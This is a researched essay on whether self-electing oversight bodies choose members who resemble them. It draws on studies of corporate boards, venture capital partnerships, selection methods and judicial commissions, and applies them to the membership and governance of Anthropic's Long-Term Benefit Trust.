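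None of these results is about sex, ethnicity or class. People's errors overlap when they rely on the same information, methods or assumptions. Background can affect all three, but nine people from nine countries who have read only the developer's safety report may share more mistakes than nine old classmates who each ran a different test.

### Does diversity beat ability?

People who think alike may also get stuck at the same point in a problem. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published what they called a mathematical theorem and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability".

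Their problem-solvers are procedures that try to improve a possible solution and never make it worse. Each one sometimes stops short of the best solution, but another can always make progress from there. They work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped, so a group containing every kind of procedure always reaches the best solution. A group of copies of the single best procedure does not, because all the copies stop in the same places. If the supply of procedures is large enough, a big random group does better than an equally big group of the top performers, because the random group will contain every kind of procedure and the top performers will all be copies of the best one.

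Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that this conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. She imagines six kinds of problem-solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group with all six kinds. Ten thousand rolls will produce far more than fifty copies of the best kind, so the "best fifty" are all identical. The theorem compares these two groups, but no employer chooses between them, because job applicants are not identical copies of one another.

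Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. If two solutions are equally good, a procedure can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group can get stuck. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good fixes the problem.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation that needed no copies. Ten procedures drawn at random from 6,840 did better together than the ten that were best individually. Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. But the groups she made as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She thinks the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

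Her objection is right about the theorem, and her test shows that more diversity of the kind they measured isn't always better. Neither overturns the weaker claim that the ten best individuals may not make the best group of ten. Page's argument for diversity in *Making the Difference* is based on people having different tools. A committee of engineers may well gain more from its first statistician than from another engineer, but that is no reason to expect the same gain from an engineer of a different ethnicity who learned the same methods.

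Overseers also have to argue about whether a change is an improvement, which the group in the model never has to do because no procedure there ever makes a solution worse. On a real committee, a statistician's correct warning is of little use if eight engineers outvote her.

### Traders and teams

Trading experiments offer some direct evidence about ethnic diversity and shared mistakes. For *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) set up experimental markets in Southeast Asia and North America, some ethnically homogeneous and others diverse. They found that prices fitted the true values 58% better in the diverse markets. Traders in the homogeneous markets overpriced more and their errors were more highly correlated, as the calculations above would predict.

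The likely reason is that people copied each other less. According to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*, people trust the judgement of those from other ethnic groups less, so they are less likely to follow their lead. In these markets, the kind of trust that Kanter's managers wanted helped to spread mistakes.

In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, Varma finds the theory plausible but the experiment unconvincing. All the traders in the homogeneous markets came from the locally dominant ethnic group, so only the diverse markets included minority traders. If those traders happened to be better at pricing, or more cautious, they could have improved prices even if diversity itself had no effect. Markets made up entirely of minority traders would have helped separate the two explanations.

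Committees also differ from markets because their members have to share what they know, while a trader who distrusts the others can refuse to pay their prices. Distrust might make committee members check each other's claims, or it might make them keep quiet.

Studies of working teams suggest that diversity usually makes little difference to performance. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich et al., 2024) combined the results of hundreds of studies. On average, performance correlated positively with demographic, job-related (such as differences in training) and cognitive diversity, but each correlation was below 0.1. Even at 0.1, a team in the more diverse half would have only about a 53% chance of being in the better-performing half.

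No kind of diversity stood out by enough to matter much in practice. The results were somewhat more favourable to diversity for complex or creative work. Finding an unfamiliar fault in a complicated system is probably closer to these tasks than to routine work, so the overall average may understate how much diversity helps overseers. But most of these teams were producing something, not checking on somebody else, so we can learn little from them about the second way likeness might do harm.

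### Directors who joined under the boss

A board may see that a chief executive is failing and still do nothing. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, suspected that directors are reluctant to act against someone who helped to appoint them. They defined co-opted directors as those who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010, 47% of the average board was co-opted.

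Boards are normally more likely to force out a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly compared with the market. This link was about two-thirds weaker when 79% of the board was co-opted (one standard deviation above the average) than when 47% was. It almost disappeared when every director was co-opted.

Coles and colleagues estimate that a chief executive with a fully co-opted board earned about 22% more than one with no co-opted directors. Co-opted boards tied pay to results no more closely than other boards did, and perhaps less, so the extra pay does not seem to be compensation for taking more risk.

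Forced departures were more common overall when the co-opted share was higher, but they were less closely related to the company's results. The higher rate may partly reflect timing, since the co-opted share tends to grow during a chief executive's time in office and a dismissal comes at the end of it. Coles and colleagues also counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, so their count must include some people who left for better jobs.

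Investors often judge a board by its proportion of independent directors, who neither work for the company nor have other close ties to it. This proportion explained little about dismissals or pay. Independent directors who were already on the board when the chief executive took office were associated with stricter supervision, and those who joined later with laxer supervision, even though both groups met the official definition of independence. As chief executives stayed longer, independent directors still made up about 69% of the board, but fewer of them had joined before the chief executive.

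A 2002 rule change provides some evidence about cause. The two main American stock exchanges required companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who were co-opted by definition, so the rule also increased co-option. Coles and colleagues used companies that already complied to estimate the rule's other effects, then subtracted them. The remaining effect of co-option on pay was clear. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction but less certain, with a t-statistic of 1.7.

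Co-option and likeness are different, although they may occur together. Westphal and Zajac found that powerful chief executives tended to get directors who resembled them. Such directors may be sympathetic because of their background, out of gratitude, or both. The data on co-opted boards include one demographic measure, whether a board had at least one woman, and this made no detectable difference to pay or to the link between results and dismissal. The measure is crude, since one woman on a board of nine can't outvote the other directors, but when directors had joined was a much better guide to how strictly the board supervised.

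The problem in these results is that the chief executive, whom the board supervises, influences who gets the seats. A board that chose its own members without the chief executive's help could avoid this problem, so the results don't show that self-election weakens supervision.

### Investors who pick their friends

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, often choose a partner from another firm to share a deal. Both partners usually sit on the company's board, so they supervise its managers as well as choosing what to buy. *The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that investors preferred partners with a similar background, and that these partnerships did worse.

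The 2012 working paper gives detailed figures for 3,510 investors and 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. Gompers and colleagues compared real pairs of investors with hypothetical pairs, in which the second investor had backed another company in the same industry at about the same time. They counted an investment as successful if the company later went public, which happened for 21% of the pairs' investments.

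| What the two investors had in common | Likelihood of becoming partners | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees from top universities | 8.5% higher | 11% higher than with one such degree |
| Same undergraduate college | 42.5% higher | 22% lower |
| Same ethnic minority | 22.8% higher | 25% lower |
| Same former employer | 64% higher | 18% lower |

These are relative changes, so a success rate of 21% would fall to about 16% for two investors from the same ethnic minority.

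Similar partners might do worse because they choose worse companies or because they work together badly after they invest. An investor may accept a mediocre deal for the pleasure of working with a friend, or turn to friends when nobody else wants the deal. Two friends may also choose a good company and then fail to challenge each other's bad ideas about how to run it.

To separate these explanations, Gompers and colleagues adjusted for signs of quality that investors could see at the time: whether the founders had started such a company before, how far the current company had developed, its funding round and how much press coverage it had received. If similar partners did worse only because they chose weaker companies, comparing companies of equal quality should remove the difference. The estimated effect of similarity fell by 17%, from 0.237 to 0.197. Gompers and colleagues attribute the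 other 83% to what the partners did after investing.

This split probably understates the effect of bad selection. Investors know much more about a company than its press coverage and its founders' history, so some of the 83% may reflect weaknesses that were visible to them but don't appear in the data. Gompers and colleagues acknowledge this, and tried to correct for it by predicting each pair's similarity from the similarity of colleagues at the two firms who had no part in the deal. Pairs predicted to be more similar also did worse. But if two firms with similar staff also tend to see the same weak deals, this method won't fully solve the problem. The published version still attributes the harm mainly to poor decisions after the investment, and reports that it was greatest in early-stage companies, where the partners presumably have the most left to decide.

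Another reason for caution is that the study counts a company as a failure even if another business bought it for a high price. Gompers and colleagues also based their ethnic measure mostly on surnames, and it covers only four minorities, so two investors from the white majority never count as ethnically alike. If majority investors kept the best deals for themselves, minority investors might have had to work together on the rest. Individual investors' ethnicity did not consistently affect their success, which is some evidence against this, but exclusion could still have affected who partnered with whom.

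Even so, similarity looks much worse in these results than in the studies of teams. This may be because managers often put teams together, while these investors chose each other. Two people who team up because they get on may skip some of the checks that strangers would make, and may keep skipping them later. Members of a self-electing body also choose their colleagues, so in this respect they are more like the investors than like those teams.

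### What likeness is good for

Similar members should find some parts of oversight easier. They can explain things to each other quickly, which matters if they have only hours to decide whether to shut a system down. They may also share confidential information or half-formed suspicions that they would hide from a colleague they didn't trust. And if they share a commitment to the body's purpose, a powerful company may have a harder time persuading them, one at a time, to abandon it.

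A friendly board could even be better for the organisation it supervises. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, and argues that managers take more worthwhile risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs over one bad year. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary results of their own that point the same way for companies whose managers need to make long-term or specialised investments.

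Cornelli and Karakaş (2013), in *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, studied buyouts, in which private equity funds take over a company and replace its outside directors with their own people. When the funds were more involved, boards dismissed fewer chief executives and based dismissals less on results, yet the companies' operating performance improved. The funds' representatives may know enough about the business to tell bad luck from bad management. So a weak link between results and dismissal doesn't prove that a board is failing to supervise.

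But the fund owns much of the company, so its representatives want the company to do well and still have a reason to be strict when they are close to the chief executive. The argument about innovation also works best when the company's owners bear the losses from failed gambles and keep the gains from successful ones. If a failure would mostly hurt outsiders, protecting managers from the consequences of taking risks is much harder to defend.

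### Which likeness matters for oversight?

Likeness is most worrying when overseers share a loyalty to the people they oversee, because that loyalty can make good judgement useless. A director who sees that the chief executive should be removed but protects him anyway is no better than one who never noticed. Loyalty among overseers is less dangerous and may help them resist pressure, though it can also discourage them from correcting each other.

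Shared beliefs matter most when overseers share them with the people they oversee. Suppose a developer misses 10% of dangerous faults, and so does the body that checks its work. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 3.7%, because the overseers are more likely to miss the faults the developer missed. So nine overseers who think like each other but not like the developer may catch more faults than nine who disagree among themselves but all learned the developer's methods.

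This applies to beliefs about how things work and what could go wrong, not to a shared wish to prevent serious harm.

Shared demographics matter less in themselves, but they can be a sign of shared loyalties or assumptions. The venture capital results also suggest that people who choose each other for their background may get worse results. Changing a group's demographics won't necessarily remove the shared loyalties or assumptions. A chief executive can appoint a varied group of people who are all grateful to him, and a technical committee can recruit equal numbers of men and women from the same laboratory.

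A body could look for shared mistakes more directly by having members write down their judgements separately before each discussion and later comparing who was wrong about what. Disasters are too rare to provide enough cases, so members would have to predict smaller things, such as which tests a system will fail, and hope that their mistakes about these resemble their mistakes about larger risks.

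## Which selection procedures weaken the preference?

A self-electing body can make it harder for members to choose people whose manner or background they like. The procedure with the most evidence is the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions. Letting someone else choose can also change who gets in, but that person may favour people like themselves too, or may be the one the body is supposed to check. Lotteries, rotation and term limits can break up a uniform group, but they don't change how members judge candidates.

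### The same questions for everyone

In a structured assessment, the organisers work out what a member has to do, write questions or exercises that sample those tasks, and give the same ones to every candidate. Assessors score each answer against a written scale, ideally before they hear what the other assessors thought. A committee that reviews surgeons might ask prospective members to describe a time they challenged a senior colleague and to find the fault in an old incident report. In an unstructured interview, the conversation follows no fixed plan, and the interviewer forms a general impression.

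In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed decades of research on selection methods and concluded that earlier summaries had overstated how well most of them predict job performance. The people an employer hires usually differ less from one another than the applicants did, which weakens the measured link between test scores and performance, so researchers adjust their results upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually picked by some other method. Selection had therefore reduced the range of their scores very little, and the usual adjustment was much too large.

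Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side:

| Method | Correlation with performance, 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | About a tenth of settings fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
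| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, someone in the better half on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of being in the better half at work. For an unstructured interview the chance is 56%. (The new estimates also weaken the comparison between fit and mental ability that Arthur and colleagues drew, since they relied on the old 0.51.)

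Years of experience predict very little, so a body that requires ten years in the field will find it hard to defend that rule on quality alone. However, these studies covered employees, and probably few of them were complete beginners.

A method that predicts performance better doesn't necessarily reduce favouritism, because performance is usually measured by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may favour people like themselves. An interview that rewarded likeness could therefore appear to predict performance. It is slightly encouraging that the average gap between Black and white candidates' scores was 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews and 0.32 in unstructured ones, although the samples differed. The consultancies that Rivera studied, which set candidates a business problem, also relied less on fit than the law firms did.

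A small board would find all this harder than a large employer does. Its members would have to agree on what good oversight looks like before they could score anyone for it, and with one vacancy a year, they would wait a long time to learn whether high scorers did better. Structured selection also helps only people who become candidates. If the chair interviews only three friends, one of them will get the seat, even if all three answer the same questions and are scored on the same scale.

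### Making people explain their decisions

Selectors may also behave differently if they have to justify their choices. In the best-known test, which concerned pay, Castilla (2015), in *Accounting for the Gap*, studied a large private company before and after it made managers accountable for merit pay decisions and made those decisions more transparent. According to Griffith's summary in *Diversity, Transparency, and Accountability*, women and members of under-represented groups among the almost 9,000 employees had been earning less than their performance and positions could explain, and the gap disappeared after the change.

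This evidence comes from one company, which introduced accountability and transparency together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Castilla had also shown his analysis of the pay gap to top managers, including the chief executive, before they adopted the new measures. Managers may have closed the gap because they knew their superiors were worried about it.

Pay decisions are also easier to check than selection decisions. The company already had a performance rating for each employee, so an unexplained pay difference between two people with the same rating stood out. A board that turns down an outsider has no rating to compare its decision with unless it scored the candidates first, so accountability probably works best together with structured assessment.

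Published criteria help in the same way if they are specific, because an outsider can check whether a new member has audited a safety system but not whether she has "sound judgement". Publication alone may not be enough. In Italy, anyone could read the committees' assessments, and connections still helped candidates.

The greater difficulty is finding someone for the members to answer to. Managers in Castilla's company had bosses who could overrule them, but the trustees of a charity with no other voting members can explain their choices only to a regulator, the public or each other. It may be that none of them has both the knowledge to spot a poor reason and the power to do anything about it.

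### Nominations without the chief executive

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the two main American stock exchanges began requiring most listed companies to have a board with a majority of independent directors and a nominating committee made up entirely of them. The exchanges proposed the rules in 2002, the regulator approved them in 2003, and companies had to comply in 2004 or 2005. Companies in which one holder controlled most of the votes were exempt.

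Guo and Masulis (2013), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, used the rules to test whether it matters who nominates directors. They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and compared those that did not meet a given rule in 2001 with similar companies that already did. They measured supervision by how much more likely a board became to force out its chief executive when results were poor.

Before the rules took effect, a fall in share performance from the 75th percentile to the 25th raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal by 1.7 percentage points at companies without a fully independent nominating committee. Afterwards, that response grew by 2 points more than it did at companies that had complied all along. Dismissals therefore became roughly twice as responsive to performance, though from a low starting point. Making the nominating committee independent had an effect even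 at companies whose boards already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Making the audit and pay committees independent had no significant effect on dismissals.

Since the exchanges imposed the rules, this is much better evidence than a comparison of companies that chose their own arrangements. It could still overstate the gain if some companies already above the new minimum relaxed their standards in response.

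This is compatible with Coles and colleagues' finding that the same rules increased co-option, which weakened supervision. Guo and Masulis measured the rules' overall effect, which could be positive even if the new directors' gratitude reduced it.

Neither result is about likeness. The closest evidence is a 1999 study by Shivdasani and Yermack, which Guo and Masulis cite. When the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, companies appointed fewer outside directors and more directors with some connection to the company. But even without him on the committee, the board still chooses its own members. New directors tend to resemble whichever side has more power, so a committee of retired bankers may replace the chief executive's friends with more retired bankers. That could still improve oversight if the bankers have no obligations to him.

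### A commission for judges

England and Wales went further and gave the choice of most judges to a new body, the Judicial Appointments Commission. Until 2006, the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, chose judges after privately consulting senior judges, which presumably favoured lawyers those judges already knew. According to the Ministry of Justice's *User guide to diversity of the judiciary statistics*, the commission began work in April 2006 to make the process clearer and more accountable, with a legal duty to select solely on merit. Its members include judges, other lawyers and lay people. Candidates now apply, and the commission shortlists them and recommends some for appointment.

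Legal Futures' *Little progress for Black lawyers and solicitors in race for bench* (2026) gives the official figures for posts that require a legal background in the year to March 2026:

| Group | Share of eligible lawyers | Share of applicants | Share of those recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 51% | 55% |
| Ethnic minorities | 16% | 30% | 18% |

Women do slightly better than men, whether compared within the pool of eligible lawyers or among those who applied. Ethnic minority candidates do slightly better than white candidates relative to the eligible pool, but among those who applied, they are only about half as likely as other applicants to succeed. The Judicial Appointments Commission may be treating minority applicants unfairly, or minority lawyers may apply earlier in their careers and so have less experience than white applicants. In *New statistics continue to show positive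 steps towards improved judicial diversity* (2026), the commission promises more work on how applicants' legal backgrounds affect their success.

New Law Journal's *Judging statistics show mixed bag on diversity progress* (2026) reports that women rose from 28% of court judges in 2016 to 40% in 2026, and ethnic minorities from 8% to 13% of all judges. Black judges rose only from 1.4% to 1.6%. These comparisons begin ten years after the reform, so they can't show what happened when the private soundings stopped. More women were also becoming experienced lawyers over the period, and the American academies elected many more women without an outside commission.

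Progress has been slowest at the top. Women hold 30% of posts in the High Court and above, compared with 49% of the most junior part-time posts in the county courts. That fits Kanter's prediction, but there are also fewer women among the likely candidates for senior posts. The Ministry of Justice's *Diversity of the judiciary* (2025) reports that 16% of male barristers and 6% of female barristers were King's Counsel, the senior rank from which many top judges come. The commission also says that few women apply to the senior courts.

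Professional background is the most persistent similarity among judges. Barristers specialise in arguing cases in court, while solicitors do most other legal work, and barristers have long supplied most of the senior judges. In the year to March 2025, solicitors made up 45% of applicants but 24% of those recommended, while barristers made up 37% of applicants and 48% of those recommended. A year later, solicitors were still 38% less likely to succeed, and the share of tribunal judges who were not barristers had fallen by five percentage points in a decade, to 60%.

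The commission has a legal duty to choose on merit, but that duty doesn't settle what merit is. If the judges and lawyers who define merit think of it as the qualities of a good barrister, the commission could apply the standard quite fairly and still appoint people like the existing judges. Barristers may make better judges, though, because they know how a courtroom works.

The pattern is similar for class. Among applicants from professional families, 14% were recommended, compared with 8% of those from lower socio-economic backgrounds. Some of that gap may come from differences in experience, which may reflect who could afford to become a barrister.

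The commission may also use diversity to choose between candidates of equal merit. In 2024–25 this rule moved 32 candidates past the shortlisting stage and decided 6 of the 914 final recommendations. Assessors seem to rate two candidates as equal only rarely. A tie-break can also do little against a preference that has already affected the scores.

### An outside appointer with a stake

In 2014, India's parliament tried to take control of judicial appointments away from senior judges by creating a six-member commission made up of the Chief Justice, the two next most senior judges, the law minister and two eminent outsiders. Any two members could block a candidate. In October 2015, the Supreme Court struck down the commission by four votes to one in *Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association v. Union of India* (Khehar, 2015). The ruling returned control of appointments to the collegium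 of senior judges.

The majority held that the commission threatened the judges' independence. Manupatra's *NJAC dismissal* (2015) quotes a passage in which the court objected to the "political executive" manipulating the constitution. The worry is reasonable, because the government is a party to many cases and a law minister on the commission would help choose the people who rule on his own department's conduct. His position would be much like that of a chief executive on a nominating committee, and supervision improved when American companies removed chief executives from those committees.

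Still, the judges were ruling on their own power. They could have objected to the minister's seat and accepted the two outsiders. Critics of the collegium had no other court to appeal to. The same problem returned in November 2026, when an NGO asked the Supreme Court to open the minutes of collegium meetings to the public. Saxena (2026), in *SC Notice To Centre On PIL Over Delay In Finalising MoP*, reports that one of the two judges hesitated to hear the case because he belonged to the collegium. The NGO's lawyer told him to go ahead, since many of the judges would be members at some point and the same objection would keep arising.

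Another complaint in the petition was that the revised procedure for appointing judges, meant to follow the 2015 ruling, was still unfinished nearly 11 years later. When asked in parliament whether the commission would return, the law minister said the government would decide its next step after that revision, according to PTI's *Process to revise MOP on judicial appointments under consideration*.

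The government still has a good deal of influence. B. R. Gavai, a former Chief Justice who defends the collegium, says the government must appoint a candidate whom the collegium recommends a second time, but has left several such candidates waiting (*Collegium system best suited for India for now*, The Hans India, 2026). *Recommended, reiterated, rearranged* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a system in which "judges recommend judges, and somebody else decides appointments". A candidate may therefore need to be both familiar to the senior judges and acceptable to ministers, which could narrow the field more than either requirement alone.

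England's commission shows that an outside appointer doesn't have to be the government. But somebody has to appoint the commissioners, and they will have their own ideas about what makes a good judge. Outside appointment works best against loyalty to the people a body supervises, provided those people don't help choose the appointers. It protects much less against similarity in general, because it mostly changes whom the new members resemble.

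### Structured tests of belief

Structured assessment and accountability mainly curb preferences that members would be embarrassed to defend. Few people would write "plays squash" on a scoring sheet or give it as a reason to a regulator. But members can openly state a preference for people who share the body's beliefs, and many will think it a virtue.

A structured interview can still favor candidates who agree with the current members. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on Sackett and colleagues' work, repeats a point accepted by personnel psychologists, that a selection method is distinct from what it measures. Assessors can ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers independently on the same scale, whether they are measuring her ability to detect a fault or her agreement with the members about which faults matter.

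When members select for agreement, a more accurate procedure makes the group more uniform because it admits fewer dissenters by mistake. Suppose half of a large pool of candidates share the members' view of the main danger, and members admit only people who seem to share it. If members can judge a candidate's view correctly 70% of the time from a casual conversation, 70% of the people they admit will share their view, and there is about a 4% chance that all nine members of a new board will. If a structured interview raises their accuracy to 95%, that chance rises to about 63%.

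Accountability has the same weakness, because a member who has to explain a rejection can truthfully say that the candidate did not meet the published requirement. Changing who appoints members can change the beliefs held on a body, but it may replace the members' orthodoxy with the appointer's.

A body that wants to keep disagreement among its members could score candidates on how well they defend their view of the risks and explain what evidence would change their minds, but not on which view they hold. Assessors who disagree with one another about the risks would be a useful check, since they are less likely to mistake a candidate's agreement with them for a good argument.

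## How do today's AI oversight bodies choose their members?

A trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company. The first five trustees came mostly from global health, AI safety (work on preventing AI from causing serious harm) and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The four who have joined since came from national security, law, economics and physics. This difference is weak evidence against homosocial reproduction, because it rests on only four choices and all nine people had led American institutions. The foundation that controls OpenAI also elects its own directors, while Meta's Oversight Board shares the selection of its members with a separate group of trustees.

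### The rules of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In its 2023 account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic argued that this duty was not enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore gave the trust a special class of stock with the power to elect and remove some directors. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit notes, but they can replace directors who refuse to.

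Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. It wanted people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect any new trustees.

The lawyers who helped to design the trust compare this with the way a hospital's directors choose new directors. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees must also consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The company cannot veto an appointment, but its influence may be strong because the trustees depend on the company for most of what they know about it. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

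Richard Fontaine's appointment as a trustee in 2025 shows a little of what consultation can involve. In Anthropic's announcement, he said that conversations with the trustees and with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, had persuaded him that the company took the risks seriously. The Amodeis, whom he would help to oversee, had therefore spoken to him by the time he joined. That was sensible if they wanted to explain the job, but it also gave them a chance to form an opinion of him.

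Morley and colleagues say that because terms last one year, trustees frequently re-evaluate each other. This lets the trust drop someone who does no work, but a majority could also use it to remove someone who keeps disagreeing with them. The trust agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders can't check how many votes an election takes or whether the trustees can remove a colleague mid-term.

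A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required grows over time. The company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement. In Murphy's terms, the trustees' power is partly derivative, unlike that of charity trustees who are their charity's only voting members.

### After the share sale

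Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (WBUR, 2026).

The sale left the founders with more formal power than they had before. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays with the company has one vote on how to use that share, so four of the seven can decide. The founders can't use it to vote on the directors whom the trust elects, but they can use it to control the election of the others.

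It may also affect the shareholders' power to override the trustees. If the override vote works like an ordinary shareholder vote, public investors can no longer change the trust without the founders, who hold more than half the votes. The founders would also need other shareholders' support, because an override takes more than a simple majority.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) states that the trust elects four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead reports that the trust elects three directors outright, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. To appoint or remove that seventh director, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls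 powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei is on that committee.

The HeadTopics article may not be fully reliable, because the site compiled it partly by machine from other outlets' reports and it gives the founders' voting power as 51%. If it is right about the seventh seat, the founders can't choose the director who might break a tie, but they can keep rejecting the trust's candidates. The trust would then have to find somebody acceptable to both sides or leave the seat empty.

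A vacancy could weaken the trust's control of the board. Anthropic says the trust gained its board majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By 7 October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. Loops reports that the company's certificate of incorporation at the time allowed the chief executive to break ties. Loops expected the company to amend the certificate again before the share sale. If the new version kept the tie rule, a vacancy in the seventh seat would still favour the founders.

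The trust thus has a strong say over who sits on the board, but the company has some say over who sits on the trust, and probably over the trust's most important appointment to the board. The effect of independent nominating committees on American boards is a reason to pay attention to who sits on this one.

### Who has served

Jason Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the American government. The other three founding trustees were the only members until Fontaine joined in June 2025. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined and that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had finished their terms.

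Anthropic (2026) then announced Ben Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. In August, Cuéllar left to become the company's head of global affairs. Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October and filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The trust then had four of its intended five trustees.

| Trustee | Served | Institution led | Main field | Earlier tie to an AI-safety or effective-altruist organisation |
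|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | RAND, a policy research institute | Security and technology policy | Worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–January 2026 | Evidence Action, a charity | Global health | Indirect: GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended her charity's programmes |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023– | Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health | Was a managing director of GiveWell |
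| Paul Christiano | 2023–April 2024 | Alignment Research Center | AI safety | Founded the centre |
| Zach Robinson | 2023–January 2026 | Effective Ventures US | Charity management | Led this effective-altruist charity |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025– | Center for a New American Security | National security | None in the announcement |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January–August 2026 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Law and international affairs | None in the announcement |
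| Ben Bernanke | July 2026– | Federal Reserve, the American central bank | Economics | None in the announcement |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026– | Harvard's science division | Physics | None in his Harvard biography |

The clearest change is in the last column. Four of the first five trustees had worked for an AI-safety or effective-altruist organisation, and the charity of the fifth, Bahl, had received money on the advice of one. None of the four later trustees seems to have worked for such an organisation. The coding is debatable because it counts jobs but not grants. Fontaine's institute has taken money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI-safety work, so counting grants as well would make the change look smaller.

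The trust has also lost its AI-safety researcher. Financial Express reports that the trust still counts AI safety among the areas in which its trustees should have expertise. But when Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trustees' collective experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics". Stubbs adds experience in experimental science. He has written about AI models that give different answers to the same research question. That work is relevant to testing AI models, but it is not the same as a career spent studying how AI might cause a catastrophe.

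Government experience was more common among the later trustees. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and served on the Defense Policy Board. Cuéllar had served in three presidential administrations, and Bernanke had run the Federal Reserve. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology. Matheny was the only founding trustee with a comparable record. Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs had also been professors at Stanford, Princeton and Harvard, whereas the five founding trustees had mostly made their careers running charities and research institutes.

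Education is harder to compare, because the announcements rarely mention it. At least five of the nine have doctorates (Matheny, Christiano, Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs), so the proportion may have risen a little.

Every trustee, early or recent, had run an organization or part of one. Harvard Gazette's *Christopher Stubbs is named dean of science at Harvard* (2018) shows that even Stubbs, a physicist, had chaired a department before he became a dean. All nine institutions are American, but this is only a substitute for the trustees' nationality, which the biographies seldom give. It also hides some variety, since Cuéllar grew up along the border between the United States and Mexico. Bahl was the only woman among the nine, and since she left all the trustees have been men.

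Shah is the only founding trustee still serving, which means he has been there for every later appointment.

### Were they choosing people like themselves?

Fontaine's appointment is the best evidence against the idea that trustees choose people like themselves. The three trustees who chose him, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, had all led charities and had at least some connection with effective altruism, while Fontaine was the head of a national security institute. Shah said that he brought a perspective the trust needed as AI became more important to global security. This looks like complementary fit, though Fontaine may also have been a replacement for Matheny, who had been the trust's expert on security.

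The next choice was less of a departure. Cuéllar, like Fontaine, led a foreign-policy institute in Washington, and Bernanke was a fellow at Brookings, another research institute there. Stubbs joined while Bernanke was a trustee, and both were professors who had chaired their departments. But people with long careers have so many traits that almost any two of them will match on something, so a chain of similarities like this one is weak evidence that the trustees chose people like themselves.

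How easily chance could explain the difference between the early and late trustees depends on who is counted as having ties to AI-safety or effective-altruist organisations, and there are several reasonable ways to count. If four of the nine had such ties, and the ties had nothing to do with the order in which people joined, all four would be among the first five about 4% of the time. The figure is 28% if only Christiano and Robinson count, on the grounds that they led such organisations when they joined, and 0.8% if Bahl counts as well as the other four.

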